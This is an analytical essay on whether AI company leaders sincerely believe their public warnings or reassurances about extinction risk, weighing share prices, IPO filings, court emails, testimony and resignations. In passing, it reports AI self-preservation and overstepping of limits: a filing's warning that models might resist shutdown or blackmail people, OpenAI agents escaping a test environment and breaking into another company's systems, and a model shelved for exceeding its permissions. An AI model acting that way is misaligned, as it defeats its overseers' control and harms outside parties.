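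SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret. The Japanese group is a major investor in OpenAI. Altman had supported a slowdown, and he had also said in an interview published on the Saturday that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list its shares. A later listing would make SoftBank wait longer for its money even if AI development continued at full speed.

The 14 September prices are also weak evidence of whether investors punish leaders for warnings, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. Musk's SpaceX, which gets part of its business from AI, fell 2 per cent after he endorsed the call. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, supported it too, but shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the other side. President Trump telephoned him on stage that afternoon to say that AI would not be taking over, and Huang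 agreed that they wouldn't let it. Nvidia still pulled the market down more than any other company. Its shares had fallen before he spoke, so the day is a poor test of how investors responded to his reassurance. But share prices seem to have depended on what each company sells, not on what its leader said about the danger.

A leader's optimism about risk may still be valuable to investors if it makes a slowdown less likely. Chipmakers would gain the most from such reassurance. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have reassured investors, as the Nasdaq's loss narrowed from 1.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But oil prices also fell from their highs during the day, which would have helped share prices.

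Most of the investors and analysts quoted in the press didn't expect much of a slowdown. Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS saw a new and considerable risk for the chip industry but didn't expect a massive slowdown, according to dpa-AFX. The fall in chip shares therefore reflects that investors now think a slowdown more likely, not the full loss a slowdown would cause. If a lasting slowdown would cut the value of chipmakers by 40 per cent, and investors thought it 15 percentage points more likely than they had on Friday, chip shares would fall by 6 per cent.

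The cost could also spread beyond chipmakers. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, asked who would pay for the leases, debts and power contracts that companies had already signed if demand for computing grew more slowly than they had planned. A company that has borrowed to build data centres still has to pay for them, so it would gain less from a slowdown than Luria's argument suggests.

### Why analysts leave extinction out

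Axios asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. He said no, and added that the end of civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Singh said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn.

An investor might ignore extinction even if he takes the warnings seriously. Suppose that in a year an AI share will be worth either 130 or 90, with equal probability, and a bond will be worth 105. The share is worth 110 on average. Now add a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, which would make both investments worthless. The average falls to 99 for the share and 94.5 for the bond, so the share is still worth 4.8 per cent more. The added risk gives the investor no reason to switch, and nothing he could buy would protect him from it.

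An investor who fears extinction might save less, because he is less likely to be around to spend the money. Lenders would then want a higher interest rate. If the annual chance of extinction rose from zero to 1 per cent, someone who used to lend at 4 per cent would need just over 5 per cent to get the same average repayment. Fear of extinction might therefore show up in interest rates generally and not in AI shares. Ten-year rates did rise by about a percentage point between February and September 2026, but AP attributes this to war, inflation and government debt, and nobody could separate a small effect of extinction fears from those.

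Smaller disasters differ from extinction because investors would survive to bear the losses. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried far less about the end of humanity than about operational and security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, which lost a large part of its market value a few years ago after releasing a faulty software update.

Even then, shareholders bear only part of the cost, since they can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $20 trillion. Its shareholders lose $10 billion a year on average, and everyone else loses $190 billion. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News'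 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. As in the models of shared-risk races, the people who gain from speed don't bear most of the risk.

If investors don't value a company less because of extinction risk, its leader gains little by telling them that extinction is unlikely. He gains more by telling them that governments won't intervene and that customers will keep buying. A low estimate of catastrophe risk may help him make that case, and a high one may help him argue that the product is powerful.

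### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public two months after Amodei's essay, and its filing described the danger at length. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* describes an earlier draft that devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risk. The public version devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk, or 28 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which had listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, or at most about 15 per cent.

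Many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover ordinary business problems, such as keeping staff, getting enough computing power and depending on a few large customers. In others, the company warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people.

Demand for the shares was nevertheless strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price and size of the offering. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for roughly $81 billion, and its banks' option on another 147 million brought the total to $93.5 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026) reports that technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, more than the $965 billion of its last private funding round but far less than the $2 trillion that the Los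 Angeles Times reported it had been seeking.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's closing price | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) | Nvidia's leadership in doubt |
| 19 November | $97.17 | Nasdaq index down 2.3% |
| 20 November | about $88–89 | end of the Nasdaq's worst week in more than six years |
| 24 November | $81.91 | Nasdaq down 1.5% |
| 1 December | $110.76 | fourth rise in a row |
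| 3 December | $121.04 | sixth rise in a row |

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day 17 per cent above the $83 offer price, so people who bought at the open had lost money by the evening (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). On 24 November the shares closed below the offer price for the first time, though Dina reported that analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive (*Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). The price touched $73.85 the next day before it recovered (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). On 3 December the shares closed 46 per cent above the offer price (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*).

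A critic could have said on 24 November that candour about risk had hurt Anthropic, and an admirer could have said nine days later that it had helped, even though the filing's 93 pages had not changed.

Several things besides the filing moved the price. A week before the listing, Basu (2026), *Jensen Huang's looming ouster triggers an AI earthquake*, reported that Nvidia's board looked likely to remove Huang. His surprise return on 23 November gave the Nasdaq its best day since April 2025, although Anthropic's shares fell that day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* lists other reasons for the early slump, including the large number of new shares and how the company and its banks had divided them among buyers. The banks had also already used the option that would have let them support the price.

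Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 per cent on 30 November, against 1.45 per cent for the Nasdaq, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). That day, the investment bank Baird recommended the shares with a target price of $125, and Amodei published an essay on the principles that AI legislation could follow. A news agency also reported in a headline that the shares had risen as an AI model was delayed by at least six weeks. The recommendation might explain the whole rise, although the essay and the delay could be read as evidence that investors value caution.

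To learn whether candour helped, we would need to know what the company would have been worth that day with a blander filing. An event study estimates this from how a share usually moves, but a newly listed share has no price history. The filing also contained little news, since Amodei had warned publicly about AI for months and investors had already had time to react.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

Other listings don't provide a fair comparison. SpaceX wrote far fewer pages about risk and listed at about $1.7 trillion. Its shares took 22 trading days to fall below their offer price, while Anthropic's took four. But SpaceX is a rocket and satellite company that also has an AI business, and it listed in June, when technology shares were near a record. By November, technology shares had been falling for weeks. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price after two trading days in 2012, although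 the company had not warned about extinction.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but then postponed it. Altman cited safety concerns, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, called for a slowdown but went ahead with the share sale. OpenAI has no share price to show how the delay affected its value, and the delay's part in SoftBank's fall can't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened that weekend. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and that Altman thinks demand for AI shares far exceeds supply.

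### Why a risk section is weak evidence of belief

American law requires a company to tell investors about its risks before selling them shares. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers have good reason to include anything that might happen, because shareholders may sue if an omitted risk comes true, and disclosing a risk that never comes true does the company little harm.

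The filing's warning about existential risk doesn't include a probability. An executive could sign it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, and even if they played down the danger in every interview. The mortgage managers' home purchases were different because the managers lost money if they were wrong.

Anthropic's founders had more choice over their letter to prospective shareholders, in which they wrote that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". They also presented the company as founded largely to help avoid AI's dangers. But the letter is part of a sales document, and Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract business customers. The filing alone can't show whether its leaders mean what they say.

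Some observers thought the disclosures might put investors off. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had every reason to question whether the company could grow with misbehaving models. He was worried about the growth of the business, as were the analysts who ignore extinction.

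### Academic event studies

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how share prices responded to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made both the power and the risks of AI obvious to investors. They tested whether investors then marked down companies that would handle those risks badly. They used the environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores that rating firms had given each company before the release to measure how well it would handle them. They left out technology companies to focus on businesses that use AI rather than develop it.

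From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, shares in the fifth of companies with the lowest scores did 2.9 percentage points worse than they normally would have. Shares in the fifth with the highest scores did about 1 point better. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and it came from the social part of the score, especially the handling of privacy and data security.

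Ceccarelli and Wang explain this with a model in which a company that uses AI faces occasional accidents, such as a data breach or a lawsuit. The chance of an accident is p₀ + η·z·(1 − s)², where p₀ is the chance without AI, z is how much the company uses AI, s is how well it manages social risks, and η sets how much poor management matters. Both z and s run from 0 to 1. If p₀ is 1 per cent, η is 0.25 and the company uses AI fully, the chance of an accident each year is 10 per cent when s is 0.4, 5 per cent when s is 0.6 and 2 per cent when s is 0.8. Because 1 − s is squared, the companies that manage social risks worst have the most to lose when investors learn that AI is risky, which fits the finding that the fall was concentrated among the lowest scores.

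The risk of an accident reduces a company's value by lowering its average earnings and by raising the return investors want, because they dislike sudden large losses. Suppose a company earns 10 a year without an accident, an accident costs 20, and investors want a return of 8 per cent from a company with no accident risk. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, the company earns 8 on average, and with a 2 per cent chance it earns 9.6. At a return of 8 per cent, it would be worth 100 in the first case and 120 in the second. If investors want an extra 2 percentage points at the higher risk and 0.4 at the lower, the values fall to 80 and about 114.

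The evidence suggests that the extra return mattered more. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts didn't differ between companies with low and high scores, but options that pay out after a large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for low scorers. Among companies exposed to AI, those with low scores then outperformed those with high scores by about 55 per cent in total over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang take this as the reward for bearing the risk, but it could also mean that investors overreacted to ChatGPT and later corrected themselves.

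Their second test is closer to what leaders say. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Altman, and press reports at the time blamed disagreements over safety. Companies with low scores again did worse than those with high scores, mainly if they were exposed to AI. Investors learned little from the dismissal about how productive AI would be, so they seem to have been reacting to risk. However, the dismissal also left them unsure who would run the leading AI company.

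Investors put a price on some dangers of AI, but these are breaches, lawsuits and fines, which a company and its shareholders can survive. Ceccarelli and Wang didn't measure the effect of warnings about extinction, and they left out technology companies, including those whose leaders give such warnings. A study of leaders' statements would need many, both alarming and reassuring, from people who run listed companies, and made on days without other big news. The two labs whose leaders' warnings moved markets in September 2026 had no share price to study until that November.

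## Do AI leaders believe what they say about risk?

Share prices and the risk sections of company filings don't show what chief executives privately think. In public, AI leaders disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and, at times, Sam Altman of OpenAI have called the danger serious. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, have played it down. All of them have a financial stake in what other people think of AI, so any of them could be expressing views they don't hold. Those who play down the danger might want to keep regulators away, and those who stress it might want their products to seem powerful and themselves responsible.

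### Tests of sincerity and their weaknesses

Comparing what a leader tells investors, staff, journalists and judges can help show whether he believes it, because people who say whatever suits them tend to tell different audiences different things. The comparison can mislead, since a disciplined liar stays consistent and an honest person can seem to contradict himself by answering different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he also thinks that current models are not an extinction threat. Someone who saw only one of these statements could badly misjudge his view.

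A statement a leader made before he had money at stake can't have been meant to protect that money. But it shows only what he thought then, and he may have changed his mind for good reasons. He may also have wanted attention when he made the statement, or had money in a related business.

Private messages are useful evidence of what AI leaders believe because the writers don't expect the public to read them. But a writer may still want to win over the recipient, and lawyers choose which messages to put before a court. Lying under oath is punishable, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a witness lied about how dangerous he thinks AI will be in 2035.

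Giving up money or power is harder to fake than a speech, though people often have several motives for it. Resigning can be evidence that a leader thinks the risk is high, but staying to keep building AI doesn't distinguish leaders who think the risk is low from those who only pretend to.

An anonymous survey would let employees answer without fear for their jobs. There doesn't seem to be a public one from the leading labs, and the results could mislead. Suppose 20 per cent of a company's employees are very worried. If 60 per cent of them reply and only 20 per cent of the others do, the worried employees will make up 43 per cent of the replies. People who think the work is too dangerous may also never have joined. And the survey would measure the staff's beliefs, which may differ from the chief executive's.

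### Emails from OpenAI's first year

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying its nonprofit mission. The lawsuit made many of the founders' early emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, reproduces them.

Altman's emails suggest that he was worried about AI. On 25 May 2015, he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it. He thought almost certainly not, in which case it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later, he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the lab they were planning.

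Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man who already feared AI and whose support he wanted. A reporter who read the case file for PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* thinks that Musk was sincere about the nonprofit mission at the time and that Altman played to it. But Altman also told the public that AI was dangerous. His blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts* dates the post to before OpenAI's founding.

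The same emails show Altman planning how to present his concern. He and Musk had discussed a public letter about regulating AI. Altman suggested releasing it after the lab was running, when he expected more people to support it, and saying something to the effect that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Someone who sincerely wanted regulation might well wait until support was greatest. But the letter would have led the public to think that the lab's work had prompted a concern he already had.

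Musk's fear also looks real, though it was largely a fear of who would control AI. In February 2016, he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. He was agreeing to pay talented researchers more at the time, so he was not using the danger to get money out of anyone.

Other private statements were less reliable. In November 2015, Musk proposed announcing $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told his co-founders the commitment was real and he would cover whatever others didn't. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

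The founders also had reasons for openness that they didn't advertise. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that publishing AI research for anyone to use could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, replied that the lab should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. When the magazine Wired asked about the policy two months later, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a draft answer that the lab might hold back dangerous technology, but he didn't mention recruitment.

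### What Musk and Altman said under oath

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI could make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). This helped his case, because he argued that only people with no need to make a profit could build AI safely. He then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is run for profit (Axios, 2026, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*).

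OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. Savitt said that Musk used to shout at OpenAI's staff for moving too slowly. He also confronted Musk about having called its safety team "jackasses", according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked to the lawyers that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described (Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026)).

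Starting xAI doesn't show that Musk was lying about the danger. If he thought that others would build AI anyway and that he would be more careful, he had the same reason to start it that Altman gave for starting OpenAI. But this reasoning would justify almost anything he did. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't show whether jurors believed his warnings, because the judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the dangers of AI.

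The testimony about Altman mostly concerned his honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a sworn deposition that he had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati now runs a competing company, so she has interests of her own. Altman testified that he considered himself trustworthy. If Murati is right, people should be careful about accepting his assurances on safety, but her account doesn't show how dangerous he thought the model was.

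### How Altman's statements changed

Altman's public record on the subject covers the whole life of his company.

| Date | What Altman said or did | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | did not exist yet |
| June 2015 | said AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" | being planned |
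| May 2023 | put his name to an open letter about the risk of extinction | maker of ChatGPT |
| July 2026 | said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, and gave no number | preparing to sell shares |
| August 2026 | complained that the industry's warnings had frightened the public | under pressure after its AI agents broke into another company's systems |
| September 2026 | called a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable | listing postponed |

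Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015) is the source for the remark about great companies, and TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) is the source for the July 2026 remark.

Altman sounded more hopeful in July 2026 than in 2015, as we'd expect if his company's success had made him more optimistic. But his views may have changed less than his remarks suggest. If AI had a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and every other danger had a lower one, AI would be the greatest threat but would still probably not kill everyone. Only his June 2015 remark clearly contradicts the one from 2026, and he may have meant it partly as a joke. Researchers have also learned a great deal about AI since 2015, so he could have become more hopeful for good reasons.

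Sam Altman's tone changed again within weeks. In August, he said on a podcast that AI builders had discussed extinction and job losses for years without explaining the benefits well (Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*). In September, he told Fortune that he didn't know how anyone could estimate the chance of extinction, but that companies should not run a risk of 10, eight or six per cent. By then, researchers had resigned over safety, and politicians of both American parties were calling for action (Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year*, 2026). He may have been responding to these events or to his audience.

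Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman also said OpenAI had never taken a 10 per cent risk and that no lab had worked out how to align AI with human values. He can consistently believe both if he expects OpenAI to stop in time. In that case, his optimism is partly a belief about his own company.

Amodei moved in the opposite direction. Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast*, found that Amodei's January 2026 essay used slightly starker language than before and gave closer dates for some risks, although Anthropic was growing quickly. If success generally made AI leaders more optimistic about risk, we would expect his warnings to have softened. His essay fits better with the theory that warnings sell the product.

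But Amodei also makes mistakes that look sincere. He projected that AI would write up to 90 per cent of code by the end of 2025. According to Kahn, the forecast seems to have come true at Anthropic, while the share at other software companies was between 25 and 40 per cent. Amodei may have generalised from what he saw at Anthropic. The forecast also made his product look good, so the mistake could be both honest and convenient.

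### Leaders who call the risk low

There is much less on record about the optimists. The court emails include some of Zuckerberg's remarks because a New York Times journalist sent them to Musk's office in April 2016, soon after he made them. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical". He said he found it far-fetched that AI was a huge danger, and much less likely than disasters caused by disease or violence. He also said machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up".

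Zuckerberg already had money at stake. Brockman's emails from the same year mention a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab and a Facebook researcher who earned $800,000 a year. The trial also released some of Zuckerberg's private texts to Musk. The ones described in SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) are about lawsuits and politics, so they don't show what he thinks of AI's dangers.

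Huang and LeCun were not parties to the lawsuit, so we learn little from it about what they say in private. When Huang agreed with President Trump in September 2026 that AI would not take over, he was protecting demand for Nvidia's chips, whether or not he meant it. LeCun has dismissed the fear of extinction for years, but mostly while he worked for Meta. He built his scientific reputation long before that, and being wrong in public would damage it. He therefore has some reason to say only what he believes, but so do the eminent scientists who disagree with him.

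We know more about the pessimists' motives because a court case made their correspondence public, and we shouldn't conclude from this that the optimists are more or less honest. One could test an optimist's sincerity by asking him to accept liability. Suppose a company promised to pay $100 billion if its model caused a disaster. If the chance of a disaster were 0.01 per cent a year, the promise would cost $10 million a year on average, and if it were 2 per cent, $2 billion. A leader who believed the lower figure would consider the promise cheap. Refusing would be weaker evidence than accepting, since any company lawyer would advise against signing. The test works only for disasters short of extinction, since money couldn't compensate anyone for extinction.

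### Acts with a cost

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore gave up money and had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably reduce its value.

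Coxon also gained attention, since his post drew more than 115 million views. Even so, it's hard to see why someone who didn't believe in the danger would leave both the company and the industry. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence of what his bosses believe. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he describes executives who choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and he doesn't identify the conversations. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

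Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the staff's beliefs and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An admission like this could embarrass Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. But it also makes Hubinger's own research seem more important, and he kept his job.

OpenAI's two costly decisions are harder to interpret. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The delay probably cost OpenAI sales. But customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already been embarrassed in July, when its agents escaped a test environment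 and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. A company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same decision. The decision shows that OpenAI took misbehaving models seriously, but people there could do that without fearing extinction.

Altman said OpenAI postponed its listing because going public would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety. Prothom Alo, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, when shares in Musk's newly listed SpaceX were falling. So he may have had a financial reason before he gave a safety one. Altman also said he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI was acting against their financial interest for the good of humanity. That would be costly if he did it, but so far he has only described doing it.

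Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November. That day, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times). Making the promise required no sacrifice, and it could reassure customers and staff. Anthropic received about $79 billion from the sale, which Amodei said strengthened the company's resolve. More money does make it easier to turn down business, but the sale also brought in shareholders who expect growth.

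Anthropic had already dropped a similar promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If that condition still applies, it conflicts with Amodei's promise whenever a rival is close behind.

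Dropping the pledge doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders thought the risk was low, because in a shared-risk race, stopping alone wouldn't protect a company that fears a catastrophe. Withdrawing a promise may even be more honest than leaving it in place with no intention of honouring it. But competition is a form of business pressure, and it led Anthropic to change its policy in February. Amodei's promise will be tested when a model is ready before its safety work is finished and a competitor is about to release a model.

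### Are the warnings marketing?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that talk of extinction is a business strategy. He writes that the tobacco industry played down the evidence of harm and called for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention to a possible future disaster so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He argues that they can then claim that only the makers of such powerful systems know how to control them.

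Kayser-Bril's main evidence is what happened in 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published their letter about extinction. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He adds that earlier official documents on AI, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, don't list the collapse of society among the risks.

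He thinks the executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked and used it than to have planned this together.

The emails and blog posts from 2015 show that Altman and Musk feared AI long before anyone proposed the AI Act, so they didn't invent the fear to defeat the Act. They could still have used a sincere fear against it later, and Altman's handling of the regulation letter shows that he considered when a warning would have the most effect.

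The failed moratorium is also weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because an executive who wants everyone to stop may have good reasons not to stop alone. This excuse works less well for Musk, who founded xAI the same year he signed the letter. He was adding a competitor to the race rather than keeping up with rivals he already had.

Whatever the warnings achieved in 2023, they were causing the industry trouble by 2026. Altman was complaining that they had frightened the public, and American politicians were demanding rules. A leader who wanted only to avoid regulation would have had good reason to stop giving warnings, but Amodei made his strongest appeal for a slowdown in September 2026. That is evidence that he was sincere, though new rules might suit a leading company like his better than its smaller rivals.

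The marketing theory also doesn't cover the whole industry. If fear of extinction were good marketing, we would expect Zuckerberg and Huang to use it, but they offer reassurance instead, perhaps because they sell different things. A company that wants businesses to trust its models might gain from seeming worried, while a chipmaker loses if AI development slows. In that case, we can't learn much about what leaders believe from their warnings or reassurances alone.

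### Has rewarded optimism become belief?

No evidence shows that rewards have turned an AI leader's projected optimism into sincere belief. Showing this would require a record of what a leader privately thought before and after the rewards arrived, and a way to rule out that he changed his mind because he had learned more. Debaters' beliefs shifted towards the side they were randomly assigned, but AI leaders' positions aren't assigned at random, so the same test can't be run on them. Altman comes closest to a before-and-after case, but few of his private views from after 2016 are on record.

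Self-interest may have shaped a different belief, that AI is dangerous but safer in one's own hands. Coxon says that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it themselves despite the risk. During OpenAI's early disputes over control, Musk said he wanted to prevent a dictatorship by DeepMind's founder, but Brockman and Sutskever warned him against a structure that could let him become a dictator himself. Each side could see that a rival might be wrong to trust himself. Someone who overestimates his own carefulness can fear catastrophe and still race to build AI.

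This belief is also convenient, since it lets people who hold it keep their jobs, their money and a clear conscience. But it isn't clear that these rewards caused the belief. In May 2015, Altman was already arguing that somebody other than Google should build AI first, when his own lab was only an idea he was asking about in an email.
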